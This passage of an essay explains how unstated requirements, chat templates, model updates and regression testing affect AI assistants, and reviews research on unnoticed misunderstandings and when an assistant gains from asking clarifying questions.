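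Success with an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt. Success rates varied more than twice as much across prompts for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A developer could therefore lose a behavior by editing an unrelated line, without changing the model.

Yang and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Most results stayed the same or improved, but results fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim, and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

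A 5.9% rate matters because a product usually depends on many unwritten requirements. If a prompt relies on ten of them, and each independently has a 5.9% chance of such a drop, the chance that at least one drops is 1 − 0.941¹⁰, or about 46%. The drops probably aren't independent, since a model that becomes less concise may also become harder to skim, so this is only a rough guide.

Yang and colleagues found that models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt contained many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of stating everything. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, so GPT-4o missed about three of the 19. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but others failed for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-4o followed the instruction to use analogies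 and examples far less often in the long prompts.

These models are now old, and newer ones may well handle long lists better. The study also used artificial prompts and did not follow developers at work. Its comparison of stated and unstated requirements is more likely to apply to newer models than the exact percentages are, because a company training a new model has more reason to make sure it still follows instructions than to preserve habits nobody asked for.

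Yang and colleagues also built a program that searched for the best set of requirements to state and left out those the model met anyway. With Llama 3.3, this raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%. But the prompts then depended on the model to meet the removed requirements by default. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing all of them whenever the model changes.

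### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens, so its developers add special markers to show where each message starts and ends and whether the user or the assistant wrote it. The rule for placing these markers is called a chat template, and different families of models use different ones. A new model can at least interpret the words in a prompt because they have ordinary meanings, but most of the markers have none, so a model learns what they mean only from its training.

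The markers are therefore about as close to Lewis's lanterns as anything in a modern AI system. Before training, the developers could have swapped the markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns, and the model would have learned the reversed code just as well. After training, only the code it learned works. The paraphrase test also gives a clear result, since a plain English sentence saying that the user is about to speak means the same as the marker but may not have the same effect.

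Most people never see a template, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic apply it on their own servers. Developers who run an open model themselves are at greater risk of using the wrong one. If they use another model family's template, the model still receives a valid string of tokens and continues it. The answers may be only slightly worse, or the model may ignore the system prompt or go on to write the user's next message. Even a marker that looks right on the screen can be wrong if the software splits it into ordinary characters when the model was trained on a single special token. These mistakes don't necessarily cause an error, so a developer may conclude that the model isn't very good.

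Something similar can happen on a company's own service when developers describe tools to a model. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for these descriptions, and its software puts them into the format the model saw in training. Some developers instead pasted the descriptions into the system prompt. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.1 on real software bugs, using the field raised the success rate by 2%, even though the information was the same. Only a test with many tasks can reveal a difference that small.

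A tool's output can also be misleading. In OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-4.1, the model edits files with a command that prints "Done!" whether or not the edit worked. The prompt explains this and instructs the model to look for warnings printed earlier. Without that explanation, the model would have good reason to take "Done!" as confirmation.

### Pinned versions

One way to avoid these problems is to keep using the same model. Claude Code accepts short names such as "opus", which point to whichever version Anthropic currently recommends, and full names that specify one version. According to Anthropic's current documentation, "opus" means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. Two colleagues with identical settings could therefore be using different models, unless those settings give a full name.

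Pinning a version only delays the change, because companies eventually retire old models. The update that brought back "ultrathink" also removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from Claude Code on Anthropic's own service. Users who had pinned either model were moved to Opus 4.6. A pin can also disappear before its model is retired. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Claude Code replaced some users' saved choice of Fable 5 with the general name "fable", and the startup display noted the change once as an automatic update. Choices saved in a project's shared settings did not change.

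Pinning a model also does not stop the surrounding program from changing. The lower default of March 2026 affected people whose model had not changed. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Combined with other prompt changes, this made the program worse at coding. It affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well as the new Opus 4.7, so staying with an older model did not protect users.

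### Regression tests

A regression test runs the same tasks before and after an update and compares the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guide recommends changing one thing at a time:

1. Run the old model with the old prompt and settings.
2. Run the new model with the same prompt and the same amount of reasoning.
3. Run the new model with one level less reasoning.
4. If something has failed, make the smallest change to the prompt that fixes it and run the tasks again.

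Such tests can miss problems. Anthropic tested its instruction limiting length internally for several weeks and saw no sign of harm. It ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

Small drops in performance are hard to detect even with a relevant test. Suppose an assistant completes 70% of its tasks, and a developer tests the old and new versions on separate sets of 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 6.5 percentage points, so a true drop of 3 points could easily be missed. The developer would need nearly 1,900 tasks per version for a 3-point drop to be twice the standard error. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces that number, but a few spot checks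 are still not enough.

User complaints are a poor way to detect problems caused by an update. Anthropic began investigating reports of worse answers in early March, but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. Three separate changes had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

A test also covers only what someone thought to include. If the team with the twelve files had tested only whether the assistant found the outdated prices, the new model could have passed while leaving clean files out of its report. As a stopgap for assistants that start to misbehave under GPT 5.1, Microsoft suggests adding a short header at the top of the instructions that tells the model to be more literal. The header can restore the general way the model reads instructions, but it can't supply a requirement that the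 developer never wrote down.

### Explicit settings

For some purposes, a setting can replace prompt wording altogether. Someone who wants Claude Code to reason more can choose an effort level from a menu and doesn't need to remember whether "ultrathink" currently works. The program also shows which level is set, and users can't change it by accident through the wording of a prompt.

The names of the settings are still conventions, though. Anthropic calibrates effort levels separately for each model, so "high" on one model isn't the same amount of effort as "high" on another. In its tests, Opus 5.5 at medium did at least as well as Opus 5 at high on coding and office work, so it advises people who switch to start at medium rather than keep their old level. Some levels also don't exist on older models. For example, "xhigh" runs as "high" on Opus 4.6.

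An update can also change the default for a setting that developers leave out. Many programs that used GPT-5.4 didn't specify an amount of reasoning, which commonly meant none. GPT-5.6 defaults to medium reasoning, so a program can become slower and more expensive after a developer changes only the model's name. OpenAI recommends checking the old default and setting it explicitly if the new one differs.

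Settings exist only for choices that many users share, such as the amount of reasoning or the length of an answer. Claude Code has no setting for listing the files that needed no correction, so the team has to ask for that list in the prompt and check after each update that it still appears.

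## Misunderstandings that neither side notices

Nobody runs regression tests in everyday use, so a misreading is discovered only if the user or the assistant notices it. People often miss misunderstandings even when talking to each other.

### How speakers misjudge their listeners

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked the speaker in each of 40 pairs to read out ambiguous sentences and convey one of two possible meanings. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have the gun. After each sentence, the speaker turned away to avoid clues from the listener's face, then judged whether the listener had understood.

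According to the Chicago Maroon, speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, but listeners chose the right meaning only 61% of the time. Another 37 people, who knew the intended meanings, heard recordings of the sentences and estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, so the overestimate seems to come from speaking. Listeners felt just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

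Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, also gives rates of 46% for speakers who wrongly thought they had succeeded and 12% for those who wrongly thought they had failed. These fit the totals if the first is a share of the misunderstood sentences and the second a share of the understood ones, since 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.72. Speakers therefore missed nearly half of the misunderstandings. When they thought they had succeeded, they were wrong about a quarter of the time (0.39 × 0.46 / 0.72). Keysar (2008), in *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, puts this figure at half, which doesn't fit the other numbers.

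The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, and in ordinary conversation the context usually rules out one of the meanings. But these speakers knew that every sentence was ambiguous, while someone who types "tidy this up" may never notice that it has a second meaning.

Keysar's chapter also describes studies closer to the situation of a person using an assistant. People conveyed sarcasm much better by voice than by email, but expected to do equally well with both. The more information two people shared, the more they confused each other when they talked about something new, although people generally expect the reverse. People who had settled on a name for something with one partner expected a new partner to use it too, even though they knew the new partner had not been there. A user who has worked with one assistant for a long time may be especially likely to overestimate what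 the next one will understand.

### Chats crossed with strangers' messages

*Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) tested whether people notice when a conversation stops making sense. Pairs of students chatted by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software sent their messages to members of another pair, who were discussing a cartoon of five different people. Every incoming message was still labeled "Partner". Afterwards the students had to say whether they had received messages from strangers, and earned $3 if they were right.

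In the first experiment, pairs looked for differences in how their two copies of the cartoon were colored. Eight of the 19 people in the analysis (42%) did not notice the crossings. In the second, pairs discussed which of the famous people they would like to spend a day with, and five of 15 (33%) did not notice. When Galantucci and Roberts counted only the people in the second experiment whose chats had clearly gone wrong, for instance because the "partner" mentioned a celebrity who wasn't in the picture, the share was still 27%.

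Some of those who answered correctly were probably suspicious and hadn't noticed anything. Galantucci and Roberts also gave 20 people the same tasks without crossing their chats, and six of them still reported crossings. Among all 40 people whose chats were crossed, including those left out of the main analysis for inconsistent answers, 26 (65%) reported crossings. If people who noticed nothing guessed "crossed" 30% of the time, as in the uncrossed chats, then about half really noticed, since (0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.5. This is a rough estimate because the groups were small.

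Four judges who knew that some chats were crossed could identify most of them from the transcripts, missing only one of 20 in the first experiment and four of 20 in the second. The students were busy with a task and had no reason to suspect a problem. Galantucci and Roberts suggest that listeners assume a remark is relevant and find some way to make sense of it, and that people avoid asking for corrections because doing so can be socially awkward.

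Too much rewriting in an email is much harder to notice than a remark about the wrong celebrity. People may also make less effort with a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI.

### Grounding acts in chat logs

People keep misunderstandings in check through grounding acts, such as asking what a partner meant. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted them in logs of real conversations with assistants. They sorted the acts into three groups:

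- Advancing acts signal understanding. A partner may acknowledge a message ("I see"), ask a follow-up question that builds on it, or simply make the next expected move.
- Disambiguating acts deal with uncertainty. A partner may ask for or offer a clarification, or may overrespond, which means giving more than the other asked for in the hope of covering what they wanted.
- Addressing acts respond to a failure. A user may repair it ("I meant JavaScript, not Python"), reformulate the request, or start a new session with the same request.

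The logs came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, Shaikh and colleagues used MultiWOZ, a set of task-based conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled the acts, and its labels matched reasonably well with those three of the researchers gave to 108 messages.

| | With an AI assistant | With a human assistant |
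|---|---|---|
| User's turns that repair a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User's turns that reformulate a request | 5% | 4% |
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant's turns that overrespond | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues' main result is that AI assistants were three times less likely to clarify than their human users, at 2% of turns against 6%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, yet their users rarely had to correct them. Their tasks were different and may have left less to clarify, so the comparison can't show how often an AI assistant should ask. But users corrected the AI assistants more often, which is harder to dismiss and suggests that the models often guessed wrong when a question would have helped.

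Failures also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of conversations had an addressing act at the first opportunity, but after one such act, the user's next turn contained another 30% of the time. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but hard requests and users who are hard to follow would also produce this pattern.

These counts include only failures that users noticed and reacted to. If an assistant misreads "tidy this up" and the user writes "thanks, now the subject line", the labeling scheme counts the exchange as a success because the user continued as expected. Silent failures are therefore missing from the 18% and from what any system learns from such labels.

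### Predicting when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to predict a user's next grounding act from the user's message alone. This is difficult because the user's next act depends partly on the assistant's answer, which the model doesn't see. The model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51.

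Shaikh and colleagues then used forecasters to select 1,740 opening messages for a benchmark called RIFTS. The messages include "I need to remove a heart" and pieces of code with no question attached. The right response to some is to clarify, to others to ask a follow-up question, and to the rest simply to answer. Seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the reasoning model o3-mini, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% that the researchers give for random choice. The models responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question but to only 2% of the others, so they scored about as well as a program that never asks anything.

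In the intervention, a forecaster read each message first. If it predicted trouble, the software added an instruction to ask for clarification or to follow up. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%, about twice the 27% scored by Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best model without help.

The result shows that even a small model can ask a question when something prompts it to. It is weaker evidence that the forecaster would work in an ordinary product, because the benchmark contains only messages whose outcome a similar forecaster had predicted correctly. The benchmark also scores only the first reply, so a model gets credit for asking whether or not the question was good or led to a better answer.

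### The suspected effect of preference training

Preference training may be part of the cause. Developers collect judgments about which of two replies is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind. Someone judging a single reply may well prefer a complete answer to a question.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for this effect in conversations between people. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and charity appeals, and had models write the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's next turn, given the same preceding conversation. The models' turns were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment. English teachers clarified in 3.8% of their turns, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5.

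The researchers conclude that preference training erodes grounding, but their evidence is mixed. They compared versions of the open model Mistral from before and after preference training on the emotional-support conversations. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of turns, while acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19%. The trained model was also worse at using both in the places where people had used them. The margins of error were wide, so the comparison supports the conclusion but doesn't establish it. More acknowledgments would still be an unhelpful change, since a model can easily say "I understand", which reassures the user whether or not it is true.

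Most of these models are several generations old. Reasoning did not help in the one case that the 2025 study tested, because o3-mini regularly started working on a problem without checking what the user meant. Some later products respond to an initial request with clarifying questions. Poelitz and colleagues mention one, Microsoft's Copilot Researcher. This step suits a tool that writes long reports, and designers can build it into a product whatever the underlying model tends to do.

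### A puzzle with a hidden board

In the benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues, a Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells a Worker how to build it from 24 similar-looking pieces. To test the effect of seeing a partner's work, the benchmark also gives the Helper a picture of the Worker's board after each move in half of the games. A person took one role and GPT-4.1 the other, with ten people in each combination of role and view.

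The benchmark measures whether the finished pattern is exactly right, how many words and turns it took, and how each side refers to the pieces. A language model also labels each message as presenting a piece, asking for clarification, repairing a mistake or accepting.

Pairs of people talk more when the Helper can't see the board, because they have to put into words what the Helper would otherwise see. Pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words either way. When a person was the Helper in these pairs, both sides clarified and repaired significantly less when the Helper couldn't see the board than when they could. With nothing to reveal an error, each side mostly accepted what the other wrote and moved on, which may partly explain their lower accuracy.

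In one game, a person building the pattern asked the model, "is that right?" The model answered that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece, when it could have asked the person to describe what they had built. In another game, where the Helper could see the board, the person had to tell the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. When the same piece came up in the next puzzle, the model again placed it unrotated, and the person had to repeat the correction. If the board had been hidden, the person would probably have assumed they had already agreed on the rotation.

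The pairs did form one convention. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it mentioned the pieces' code numbers, such as "ID 10", and some people began to use them. The numbers left no doubt about which piece the person meant, but the person had to remember them or ask the model for a list.

### A rule for when to ask

Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which grounding depended on the chance that partners don't share a piece of information, the cost of sharing it, and the cost if it stays unshared. The same three quantities give an assistant a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that its reading is wrong, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and *k* the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

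p × C > k

Suppose answering a question takes the user half a minute and undoing an unwanted rewrite takes ten minutes. The assistant should ask whenever *p*, the probability that the rewrite is unwanted, is above 0.5/10, or 5%. If the user can undo the rewrite in one minute, the threshold rises to 50%, and the assistant should usually go ahead. If a coding agent might work in the wrong direction for two hours and waste two hours of the user's time, the threshold falls to about 0.4%.

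A user can quickly undo a rewrite only if they notice it, so silent failure changes the calculation. Suppose the user notices two times in three and loses a minute, but otherwise sends the email and spends an hour dealing with the consequences. The average loss is then ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 60, or about 21 minutes, and the threshold falls from 50% to 2.4%.

A question is also more useful if its answer applies to later requests. Suppose one user in 25 means a light correction by "tidy this up", a wrong edit wastes ten minutes, and a question takes half a minute. For a single request, the expected loss from not asking is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 minutes, slightly less than the time a question takes, so the assistant goes ahead. But a user in that minority who types the phrase thirty times, and never notices the misunderstanding, gets the wrong edit thirty times. If the assistant can remember the answer, one question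 prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes. An assistant that starts every conversation afresh loses most of this benefit.

### Confidence in the wrong convention

The rule depends on the assistant's own estimate of *p*, which is wrong when the assistant has learned a different convention from the user's. Suppose an assistant has come to treat "tidy this up" as a request for a rewrite and puts the chance of error at 1%. It calculates an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 minutes and doesn't ask. If the user has always wanted only the spelling corrected, the chance of error is close to 100% and the expected loss is nearly ten minutes, so the assistant has made the wrong choice despite following the rule correctly.

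Making the assistant more cautious about wasting time helps only a little, because with *p* at 1%, a mistake would have to waste more than 50 minutes before the assistant asked. Like the riders with the wrong lantern code, the assistant has no doubt to resolve. Keysar and Henly's listeners had the same problem, since their confidence did not depend on whether they had understood.

The forecaster in the 2025 study partly avoids this because it estimates the chance of trouble from earlier users' reactions, not the assistant's confidence. It can recognize the kinds of request that drew complaints, but it was trained on logs in which silent failures look like successes, so it will tend to miss the kinds that failed without complaint. An update that changes a phrase's effect could also make its training data out of date.

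An assistant could instead ask now and then even when it feels sure, and use the answers to check its estimates. Asking about one request in fifty would be little trouble, but it would take a long time to uncover one user's private convention. The assistant could also report what it did in enough detail to expose a misreading, for example, "I rewrote four sentences and changed 'we hope to deliver in May' to 'we will deliver in May'." A user who had wanted only the spelling corrected would have a good chance of noticing the problem. Like the picture of the board in the puzzle, such a report lets one partner check the other's work even when neither has doubts.

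### The cost of constant confirmation

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier study that an assistant that always checked would be tiresome. If each question takes half a minute, and 1% of requests would otherwise lead to an error that wastes ten minutes, asking before each of 100 requests would take 50 minutes and save ten on average. Questions can also lead people to reveal private information that the task doesn't need.

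Many confirmations wouldn't save even that much. Let *r* be the share of wrong readings that a question would correct. The rule then becomes

r × p × C > k

"Shall I tidy this up now?" has an *r* of zero, because the user will say yes whichever edit they have in mind. "Only the spelling, or the wording too?" has an *r* close to 1. Both would count as checking with the user, but only the second would show which of the two conventions the user is following. GPT-5.2's routine confirmations in the basket game were mostly like the first question.

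Telling a model to ask more doesn't ensure that it asks at the right moments. In the 2023 study, a prompt designed to encourage grounding led GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support turns, compared with 28% for people. Its clarifications rose from none to about 1% of turns, but they coincided with people's clarifications no more often than expected by chance.

Frequent questions can also make later ones less effective. A user who has approved twenty harmless confirmations may approve the next without reading it, even if it describes an unwanted rewrite. The question still takes up the user's time, but *r* has fallen almost to zero, and the assistant now has a "yes" on record for an edit the user didn't want.
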